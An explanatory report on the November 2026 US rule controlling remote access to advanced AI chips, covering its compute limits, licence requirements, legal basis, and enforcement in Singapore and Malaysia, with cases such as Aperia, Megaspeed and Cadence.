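WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much, although that allowance applied to purchases rather than remote access. 95 H100 servers would need only about 1.2 megawatts including cooling, on the assumptions used for the invented Indian order, while BIS's 2025 guidance singled out data centres above 10 megawatts. Megaspeed's delivery of 17,544 Blackwell chips in November 2025 came to roughly 947 million TPP, nearly 80 times the limit.

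TPP measures the speed of hardware regardless of how long it is rented, so a company that rents 758 H100s for a day would seem to exceed the limit just as one that rents them for a year does.

### Whose computing power counts?

The limit applies to computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, and BIS reads "for" broadly. It counts computing power supplied to a tenant from another country if that tenant trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to one. A data centre in Malaysia with only Japanese tenants could still exceed the limit because of work they do for clients in Shanghai.

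The limit also covers "linked data centres", which are sites connected by a physical or digital network so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. For example, a provider might rent a Chinese company 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 in Johor, with each site supplying about 6.3 million TPP. If the two sites are linked, their total is about 12.7 million TPP and the provider needs a licence. If they aren't, each site is counted separately and falls below the limit.

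The rule is less clear on whether a data centre has to add up the computing power it supplies to unrelated Chinese tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which favours counting the tenants together, and an operator that does so will still comply if regulators later adopt that reading.

### What suppliers and data centres now have to ask

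Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes data centres' customer checks as effectively mandatory, because BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a restricted use if a data centre won't explain its checks.

The data centre must check whether anyone located or headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. This goes further than the headquarters test. For example, a Singapore company could have no Chinese parent but be wholly owned by a Singaporean who lives in Shanghai, as Tan Yong Pong of Megaspeed reportedly does. A data centre renting to his company would now have to find out that a person located in China controls it.

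Lawyers disagree about what follows from such an answer. Jones Day describes the licence requirement as covering companies that people in China own or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests only that BIS appears to be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. But the requirement, as most of the firms quote it, depends on headquarters. On that wording, Chinese control alone doesn't make a licence necessary, though it is a strong reason to ask where the company is really run. A cautious supplier would apply for a licence if the answer was unclear.

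Suppliers must give buyers written notice of when renting out the chips requires a licence and, according to Legal 500, must keep a record of that notice. The notice will mainly matter in later disputes, because a data centre that has received one will find it hard to argue that it thought the rules stopped applying at delivery.

### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the new licence requirement because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

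BIS reviews these applications case by case too. It considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its authorities work with BIS on enforcement, so a buyer's chances depend partly on its host government. BIS has also warned that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their standing in the export control system.

A seller that uses the exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent must report each such shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report for a server shipped on 10 December 2026, for example, is due on 4 January 2027. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product and its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

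BIS will therefore get details of most lawful shipments to these countries, either in a report or in a licence application. These include servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, which never pass through US customs.

The American exclusion doesn't apply to the data-centre control. An American cloud company can receive servers in Johor without a licence for Malaysia, but it needs one if it will rent more than the limit to Chinese tenants.

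### Does the rule add the United Arab Emirates?

Holland & Knight told clients that the rule also imposes a new licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), except for transactions involving only preapproved companies. BIS's summary lists only the other five countries.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) instead says that the rule preserves favourable treatment that BIS gave the UAE in July 2026. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on BIS's approved list.

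The two firms describe nearly the same requirement and disagree mainly about whether it is new. BIS's 2023 rules covered the UAE, so the licence requirement is not new there. BIS may have had to write it into the regulations separately after changing the UAE's country group in July. A seller would be wrong to treat the UAE as a sixth country with a high risk of diversion, but still needs to check whether a licence is required before shipping there. The data-centre control applies everywhere abroad, including the UAE.

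### The exclusion for recommender systems

A data centre can rent any amount of computing power to a Chinese company without a licence if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". This is a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the software that selects the next video in an app. BIS exempts these systems because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security.

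The system must do nothing else. It can't generate text, images, video or software, or contain a model that does. A Chinese shopping site could rent 2,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show its customers, but not if the same system also wrote their descriptions. As shops build generative AI into more of their services, fewer of their systems are likely to qualify.

Anyone relying on the exclusion must send BIS the name of the Chinese company, the TPP supplied and an account of the checks on the customer. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exclusion conflicts with the preamble, because the exclusion has no end date but the preamble indicates that operators serving recommender systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence. Katten recommends confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

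### When the duties begin

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The licence requirements and the duty to send notices take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Last day to complete shipments that were already on their way on 19 November and did not need a licence under the old rules |
| 18 or 19 January 2027 | The comment period ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence to continue |

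Law firms give two dates for the end of the comment period, probably because the sixtieth day, 18 January, is a US public holiday. The earlier date is safer for companies that want to submit comments to BIS.

The February deadline is harder to meet because a data centre must have obtained its licence by then, and the timing depends on BIS. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an application is not enough. A data centre that misses the deadline and carries on faces "future export restrictions", but Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to one that applied and is still waiting.

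BIS also doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that brings an existing data centre under the deadline. Most of the firms assume it means the same 12,000,000 TPP. The 90 days apply to existing rentals and not to new hardware, so a data centre above the limit has needed a licence for any new advanced chips since 19 November.

### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

The 2023 headquarters test requires a licence to ship chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Most of the industry took this to mean a Chinese company that received the chips. In the preamble, BIS now maintains that the test always covered shipments on a Chinese company's behalf as well. On this reading, a seller has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was the purchaser, directly or indirectly, or used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that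 broke this requirement to report themselves.

The old test, as BIS now reads it, and the new control can give opposite results:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Share of the total | 2023 rule, on BIS's reading | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s (9.5 million TPP) | 60% | Licence | No licence |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | 10% | No licence | Licence |

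A provider therefore has to check both, and staying under 12,000,000 TPP won't protect a small data centre with one big Chinese tenant.

National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers it contestable. In BIS's defence, its old advice that cloud computing was outside the EAR concerned supplying computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns shipping chips, and a seller could have shipped chips "for" a company that only meant to rent them. But BIS did not publish the 50% test until November 2026, and its May 2025 warning about military-intelligence and weapons uses would have been odd if any rental to a majority Chinese-owned tenant already needed a licence.

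Nvidia and other suppliers treated sales to Megaspeed as lawful even though Alibaba was to rent the chips. Under this reading, BIS could now argue that they needed a licence if Alibaba was using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Alibaba's share is not public, and BIS's stated reason for listing Megaspeed was the risk of diversion, not unlicensed rental.

### A Singapore cloud provider before and after the rule

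Merbau Cloud is an invented company that began as the Singapore unit of an advertising group in Hangzhou. In 2024 the group sold it to a Singaporean engineer, who runs it from Singapore and has no remaining ties to the seller. Merbau has 2,000 H100s in one hall:

- A Beijing AI company rents 900 of them, or 14.2 million TPP.
- A Singapore studio that trains models for a Shanghai carmaker rents 300, or 4.7 million TPP.
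- Local banks and universities rent the other 800.

Merbau now wants to buy a GB300 rack for the banks.

| Question | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Can a seller ship the rack without a licence? | Yes, because Merbau has no Chinese headquarters or parent | No, because the rack is going to Singapore and to a data centre above the limit |
| Can Merbau keep renting to the Beijing company? | Yes, as most lawyers understood the rules | After 17 February 2027, only with a licence |
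| Does Merbau have to know whom the studio works for? | BIS advised suppliers to ask about AI training for Chinese companies | In effect yes, because work for the carmaker can count towards the limit |
| What if Merbau won't discuss its tenants? | A red flag for its supplier | A red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use |

Merbau's earlier purchases appear not to have needed a licence, even under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule, because the Beijing company rents only 45% of the hall. If the company had rented 1,001 chips, BIS could argue that the seller had needed a licence all along.

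If Merbau doesn't want to apply for a licence for its rentals, it can reduce them. The size of the reduction depends on whether it has to count the two tenants' chips together. If it does, the tenants can have 757 chips between them, so the Beijing company would have to give up nearly half of its 900 if the studio kept all 300 of its own. If it doesn't, the Beijing company can keep 757. Moving some of the chips to a hall in Johor would make no difference if Merbau ran the two halls as one system.

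The rack would still need a licence because Singapore is one of the five countries. The rule does not refer to where a company began, and if Merbau is genuinely Singaporean, BIS would review the application case by case. But if the Hangzhou group had kept control, for example through a nominee, Merbau would have a Chinese parent. Katten notes that BIS presumes it will refuse licences for direct sales to such companies, apart from some less powerful chips destined for China or Macau. The supplier therefore still has to find out whether the 2024 sale was real, even though it now needs a licence either way.

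Merbau also has to ask its tenants the same questions that suppliers have been asking it. If the Beijing company sold its Singapore office to an employee, and that office then rented the same 900 chips, Merbau would need to look into the sale.

### Can BIS control a service?

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns goods, software and technology. BIS had previously said, in 2009 and again in 2014, that cloud computing was outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend BIS's authority to the service of providing remote access, and doubts that the Act clearly allows all of that extension.

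The best evidence for that doubt is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given BIS power over cloud access to controlled technology. BIS lobbied for it, and Congress has not passed it. The lobbying isn't an admission that BIS lacks the power, since an agency may want a clear statute to discourage lawsuits even if it thinks it already has the power. But a court could reasonably ask why BIS no longer needs the bill.

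The government answers that it is still controlling chips. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls and built it from concepts already in the EAR. A licence depends on a shipment or on a change of end use, which the EAR have long treated as an in-country transfer. The Wiley alert partly supports this view, concluding that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

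That answer is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with the goods they receive, and whether a data centre will serve Chinese companies is part of how it will use the chips. The answer is weaker for a data centre that received its chips lawfully and later changes tenants, because only data moves. It is weakest for a data centre whose tenants haven't changed since before the rule, which must get a licence by 17 February even though it has neither received a shipment nor changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift, and a legal challenge would probably start with that omission.

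A data centre operator that ignored the deadline on these grounds would take a large commercial risk. Even if it eventually won in court, it would need licences for new chips while the case was pending, and BIS could put it on the Entity List.

### Seeing the customer's customer

The government has good reasons for including the provisions on linked data centres and indirect access. Without them, a provider could split one Chinese customer's work between two sites and stay under the limit at each, or the customer could have a friendly company in Singapore sign the contract.

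Both are hard to apply to the way cloud companies work. Large providers routinely connect their sites to move work between them, so a provider with ten data centres may have to treat them all as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects this to be a technical challenge and advises companies to document how they reach their totals.

Indirect access is a bigger problem because the data centre has to rely on others for the information. It knows how many chips a tenant rents and who pays the bill, but it usually can't see what the tenant is training or who will receive the model, and many existing contracts give it no right to ask. The tenant may not know either. A Singapore start-up that sells an AI model to thousands of businesses could easily have a few customers with parent companies in China, and BIS's wording covers "providing" models to such customers as well as training models for them.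 It is unclear how much of the start-up's computing power would then count towards the limit.

The knowledge standard limits the burden somewhat, but suppliers and data centres can't be sure how many questions they have to ask, because BIS requires "sufficient" information without explaining how much that is. Katten recommends that data centres screen their tenants' beneficial owners, keep a running total of TPP for each group of related customers, and write contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and allow audits. Those contracts would help against a careless tenant, but a tenant fronting for a Chinese company would sign them too, so the data centre would have to use its audit rights to discover the arrangement.

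## What can Singapore and Malaysia find out and enforce?

The contracts that lawyers recommend let a supplier see only what its customer agrees to show. Police and customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia can demand more, but they enforce local law, not the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and they cannot follow a server once it leaves their country. A supplier lacks these powers, so it usually starts its checks with the company registers.

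### What the company registers show

Anyone can search the company registers of Singapore, Malaysia and the British Virgin Islands for a small fee. The British Virgin Islands, where Megaspeed's first owner after 7Road was based, publishes much less than the other two.

| Information | Singapore | Malaysia | British Virgin Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Public | Public | Names of current directors, on request |
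| Shareholders | Public | Public | Private unless the company chooses to publish them |
| Former names | Public | Public | Public |
| Accounts | Public, except for some closely held companies | Public, with a similar exception | Not public |
| Beneficial owners | Filed, but only authorities can see them | Filed, but mostly only authorities can see them | Filed, but mostly only authorities can see them |

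Companies declare all of this themselves, often through secretarial firms, and registrars generally record it without investigating. Singapore expects secretarial firms to check their clients. Singapore Police Force (2026) noted that the regulator cancelled the registration of one firm, 1LW Business Consultancy, in January 2024 for breaching money-laundering controls.

For a private company, Singapore's electronic register is the legal record of who holds the shares. A supplier can rely on it to find the month when Swiftdata became Megaspeed's owner, but it doesn't show whose money Swiftdata used. Since June 2025, companies have also had to tell the registrar which directors and shareholders are nominees, and for whom. The public can see that someone is a declared nominee, but not whom they act for. If the register doesn't list Tan Yong Pong as a nominee, he could still be an undeclared one.

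Singapore excuses a solvent private company from filing accounts if it has no more than 20 shareholders and no other company has an interest in its shares. Megaspeed doesn't qualify, because Swiftdata owns it, so reporters could read its accounts for 2023 and 2024. Swiftdata belongs to one man and may well qualify, in which case it would never have to make public the accounts most likely to show how it paid for Megaspeed.

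A customer's business partners sometimes disclose more than its own filings do. Crescendo, a property developer listed on Malaysia's stock exchange, had to report on land in Johor that it was selling to MSFusion. According to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, Crescendo described MSFusion in its filings as a Megaspeed subsidiary and reported that MSFusion owed RM225.9 million (more than $50 million) on the land in August 2026. MSFusion had paid by 9 September, but Crescendo did not identify the source of the money in its announcement.

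### Singapore's policy on other countries' export controls

Singapore enforces its own Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which follows multilateral agreements and UN Security Council sanctions. The United States imposed its chip rules unilaterally. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry told Parliament in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025) that the country has no legal obligation to enforce unilateral rules, but expects companies to take them into account where they apply. WorldECR (2025) reported that an official advisory in April 2025 repeated this specifically for advanced chips.

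The expectation carries no penalty of its own. A company commits an offence in Singapore if it lies or lacks a permit that Singapore requires. The Ministry of Trade and Industry lists false documents, incorrect declarations and unlicensed brokering of strategic goods among the possible breaches. In April 2026 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, confirmed that Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

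A company that told its supplier and Singapore's customs officers that its servers were going to Shenzhen could break US law without committing fraud in Singapore. But the supplier would refuse the sale, so a buyer that wants chips for a forbidden destination nearly always has to lie to someone, and Singapore can prosecute it for lying.

### The Aperia case

Singapore's main prosecution of this kind began with an anonymous tip-off. Police and customs officers arrested nine people in raids in February 2025. Prosecutors have since charged five people and six companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*.

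| Accused | Alleged role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Its chief financial officer | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Its head of sales | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Three Aperia companies | Supposed end users of the servers | 8 of fraud between them |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others |
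| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of servers | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of consenting to money laundering |
| Superphi | Bought servers from Aperia | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia | 35 of money laundering |

Prosecutors allege that Wei, Lim and Woon conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) places these statements between November 2023 and February 2025. CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* reports that the three allegedly made them in end-user certification forms. BIS recommends the same kind of document to chip sellers.

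In effect, prosecutors accuse Li of a different lie, passing off a reseller as a cloud provider. The police say he told Super Micro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. He also allegedly claimed to be an employee of the company, which investigators say he controlled. Suppliers can look up a company's directors in the register, but not its employees.

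Prosecutors brought the newest charges, which concern the 917 servers, on 13 November 2026. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly acquired the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and each transaction is a separate charge. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values them at more than $100 million. A total near that would average about $110,000 a server, which is cheap for a machine with eight top-end chips. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

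#### What prosecutors must prove

To prove fraud, prosecutors need to show that the accused dishonestly or fraudulently made a false statement in connection with the purchase. For the three Aperia managers, they also have to prove an agreement. They don't have to prove that any chips reached China or that anyone broke US law, which makes the charge practical for a country that can't trace where the servers ended up.

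The sales to Superphi and NJ Global could help the prosecution, because a company that resells its servers is hard to describe as their end user. Resale alone may not be enough, though, because Aperia might have meant to keep the machines when it signed the forms and changed its plans later. Orders and messages from before each signature would be the best evidence of what Aperia intended.

The charges against Shi's two companies depend on that fraud. Prosecutors have to show that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's crime, that the companies had "reasonable grounds to believe" they were, and that Shi consented. The "reasonable grounds" standard resembles "reason to know" in the EAR, and it can make a buyer liable even if the buyer never communicated with the original supplier.

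#### What the defendants say

Wei has indicated he is not guilty, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". The Aperia Group denies wrongdoing and describes the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several countries. It wants the court to consider the "regulatory flux". That argument would be stronger against a charge of breaking US export rules, which changed repeatedly, than against a charge of lying about who would use the servers. Shi's lawyer said he was cooperating with the investigation. Li's lawyers declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal.

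The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The police have also blocked the sale of a S$55 million house (about $42 million) that Wei allegedly bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud. The risk of losing such assets may deter a middleman more than the risk of being listed by the US government.

### Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed

Singapore has not charged Megaspeed, but Li is reportedly a link between the two cases. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that he had worked with Alice Huang for years and taken part in Megaspeed's major decisions. He is not among the directors reporters have found on Megaspeed's register, so a search of its directors would probably have missed him.

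The Journal also reported that some of the servers Megaspeed brought to Malaysia later went to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company, in violation of US export controls. This allegation is more specific than BIS's reference to a "significant risk" of diversion. No authority has publicly confirmed it, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

The police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They wanted to know whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to those declarations. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* sets out the home affairs ministry's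 account.

The police gave Huang a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for giving them inaccurate information that downplayed her role at Megaspeed. The warning did not concern what happened to the servers. The police also barred her from returning to Singapore. They gave back her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The authorities can search the company's office and read its files, but they can't easily question the people who ran it. "Insufficient evidence" therefore describes what the police could prove about Huang by February 2026, and a supplier shouldn't treat it as clearing the company.

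The police have also struggled to get evidence from the United States. They sought information about Super Micro, which gave "limited cooperation", and have asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. The ministry says it has received little. A supplier's records matter in these cases because they show what the buyer promised. The ministry has not said whether the missing records affected its decision about Huang.

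The New York Times reported that US officials shared their concerns about Megaspeed with Singapore after their 2024 visit to Johor. The ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to check the company. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true if US officials waited until then to share what they had seen.

### Malaysia's permit rule and Speedmatrix

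Malaysia controls AI chips when they leave the country but not when they arrive. Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, transships or transits high-performance US AI chips from or through Malaysia has needed a permit from the trade ministry under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* adds that giving customs false information about such goods is an offence under the Customs Act 1967.

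Speedmatrix could therefore import its servers without a permit. It could also rent them out without one, since nothing leaves the country when a tenant logs in from Shanghai.

The legality of any onward shipment depends partly on its date. Speedmatrix began receiving restricted Nvidia technology in June 2024, about 13 months before the permit rule. If some of those servers left Malaysia in that period, the exporter would not have broken the permit rule, though it might have broken older ones. The Strategic Trade Act already covered some semiconductors, as Malaysia's trade minister at the time pointed out in CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*, and a false customs declaration could be an offence whatever the date.

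Malaysia's public position on Speedmatrix changed within days:

- On 10 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there was no investigation because nobody had given the ministry evidence of a breach.
- On 12 November, he said Malaysia would look into the company, although no foreign authority had made a formal request, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti*.
- On 13 November, the ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country and, if so, whether the shipments were legal.

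The ministry also said it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Megaspeed had cited the ministry's site visits in its defence, but the ministry described them as part of its regular monitoring of data centres. A supplier that hears of a government inspection should ask for the inspection report, or ask the agency what it checked.

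Tom's Hardware reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. The customs check was only just beginning, so this was weak evidence that the hardware was still there. To find out, officials would have to compare the imports in customs records with the machines now in Speedmatrix's data centres and warehouses. An import permit would have made this easier by recording each machine's serial number and planned location on arrival.

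### How a company can obey both countries' laws

Each government can see part of a sale and depends on the others for the rest.

| Government | What it can examine | What it can punish | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Company files, customs declarations and people in Singapore | Fraud, false declarations, missing permits for strategic goods | Foreign suppliers' records and the servers' final destination |
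| Malaysia | Imports, data centres and declared exports | Unpermitted exports of US AI chips, false customs information | What the buyer promised its supplier |
| United States | Licence applications, exporters' reports and American suppliers' records | Breaches of the EAR | Access to premises and people in Singapore and Malaysia |

Suppose that in early 2025 a Singapore company bought 100 eight-chip H100 servers from a Taiwanese maker. It truthfully said that its Malaysian subsidiary would install them in Johor and rent them out. The servers passed through Singapore with correct papers and entered Malaysia without a permit. In 2026 the subsidiary rented all 800 chips to a company in Shanghai.

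Nobody in this example lied, and no server left Malaysia, so neither Singapore nor Malaysia has a reason to investigate. The rental is above the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule, so after 17 February 2027 it will need a US licence. But BIS may not know about the rental, because the shipment from Taiwan never crossed a US border and the contract is in an office in Johor.

Suppose the subsidiary had instead sold the servers to a buyer in a third country in May 2025. If the Singapore company had honestly expected to keep them, it would have made no false statement. Malaysia did not yet require its new permit. The sale could still have broken US law, but Malaysia, the country best placed to spot it, had little reason to look. The permit rule has since closed much of that gap, at least for exporters who apply.

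### What joint checks would change

On 24 November 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was working with Washington on a way for "America [to] do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reported that the arrangement would include sharing information. The two countries had already agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

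Singapore has helped with such checks before, including a BIS visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 that covered goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use. A standing arrangement could make such visits quicker and more frequent, but it would not turn US export rules into Singapore law. A company that failed a check would face only US penalties unless it had also lied or broken another Singapore law.

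However, checks in Singapore would cover few of the chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong said the government knows exactly how local data centres use that 1%. Most of the rest never enters Singapore. A company like Megaspeed has its directors' records and contracts in Singapore but its servers in Malaysia and Indonesia, so inspectors would need access to all three countries at about the same time.

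The exchange of records could matter more than the visits, because Singapore's fraud cases depend on what buyers told suppliers, and American suppliers hold much of that evidence. Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". Malaysia says it is working closely with both governments, but it has not announced a similar arrangement for US checks.

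A supplier can connect some of these records without waiting for governments. It can ask the customer for the Singapore export declaration, the Malaysian import entry and the data centre's receipt, and match the serial numbers against its own invoice. If the customer later says it has moved the machines out of Malaysia, the supplier can ask for the Malaysian permit as well as any US licence.

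## Do these checks work, and what happens to a seller that fails them?

A supplier can collect every permit and receipt and still sell to the wrong buyer. US law can then penalise the supplier even if the buyer deceived it. Whether the case can become criminal depends on what the supplier knew.

### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty for most violations without proving that the seller knew anything was wrong, a standard called strict liability. In a criminal case, the Justice Department must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

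| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS | The Justice Department |
| Maximum financial penalty | $374,474 a violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher | $1 million a violation, or up to twice the gain from the crime |
| Maximum prison term | None | 20 years |

The fixed civil penalty dates from January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations*. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they use to adjust it, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Smuggling, a separate offence that prosecutors often add, carries up to 10 years in prison, according to realamericasvoice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*.

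The penalty limit that matters for AI servers is twice the transaction's value. If the distributor in the invented Indian order had shipped all $300 million of servers without the required licence, BIS could have sought a penalty of up to $600 million.

Strict liability is limited because some licence requirements, including the new data-centre control, apply only if the seller has knowledge. A seller whose customer hid a Chinese tenant may therefore not have broken the data-centre rule. But a seller that ships to a company on the Entity List has broken the rules even if the company used a name the seller didn't recognise.

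David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, considers the penalties too low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that the fixed sum is less than a third of the roughly $1.2 million available for arms export violations. That difference matters for small shipments but would not matter for an order worth millions.

### Cadence and the customer with two names

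Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to break export controls. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which went on the Entity List in February 2015 over its supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to sell to the university for five years, using the name Central South CAD Center for the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million.

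A name search would have found nothing until June 2022, when BIS added CSCC to the university's entry. But Cadence had been selling to CSCC since 2002, and employees across the company had seen signs of who the customer was.

| Where the sign was | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Customer database | CSCC's address was 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist; the university has a 54 Deya Road |
| Sales | Staff requested training invitations for CSCC employees, and the letters went to the university's School of Computer |
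| Engineering | Technicians worked on equipment at the university, and one described the site as a "military based campus" |
| Finance | CSCC had no published accounts, no entry with the credit agencies and almost no trace online |
| Senior management | A regional vice-president knew that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputers, the reason for the university's listing |

Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China warned colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Employees in China, some of whom earned commission on the sales, also hid the customer's connection to the university from the company's compliance staff.

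In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user was involved, but sales continued for another 20 months. Cadence's American lawyers found the link in September 2020, when a change in BIS's rules led them to check customers more closely.

Cadence stopped sales to CSCC, then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. One employee called the two "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer as a further violation, under General Prohibition Ten, because Cadence had reason to know that the earlier exports were illegal. Cadence put Phytium on hold in March 2021, eight days before Phytium itself went on the Entity List.

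BIS set its penalty at $95.3 million, slightly more than twice the value of the 56 transactions. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the combined total was more than $140 million, about three times the value of the transactions. Cadence must also carry out two internal audits.

The same order contains an example of strict liability. Gaps in Cadence's systems let three other customers, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, download its software after BIS listed them. BIS charged these downloads as violations even though it did not allege that Cadence knew about them, and most of the software was unusable without a key that Cadence had withheld.

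The case shows that a supplier's own records can be better evidence about a renamed customer than a company register. Email addresses, service visits and invitation letters connected CSCC to the university years before any public list did. A supplier could search its records for matching people and addresses whenever BIS lists a company. It should be equally careful when a customer it has just dropped asks to move its contracts to another firm.

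But Cadence had dealt with CSCC for 13 years before the listing, while a server maker that first dealt with Megaspeed in 2024 had no past dealings to search.

Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* presents the case as a response to members of Congress who had complained that BIS wasn't using its full definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. The case doesn't show how little evidence would be enough to establish knowledge, because Cadence admitted that employees knew who the customer was, so BIS didn't have to rely on missed red flags alone.

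### What prosecutors say about the sellers

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments announced that 17 defendants had faced charges in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the announcement included no charges against Megaspeed. Four cases that became public between November 2025 and March 2026 involve 13 individual defendants, who probably make up most of the 17.

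In one case, the buyers allegedly deceived the seller with a certificate like the one BIS recommends. Tommy Shad English, supposedly acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian firm in October 2023 and certified that they weren't going to China. Before a compliance review in January 2024, he asked the seller to add two associates to the emails. The seller replied that one of them had a company based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026).

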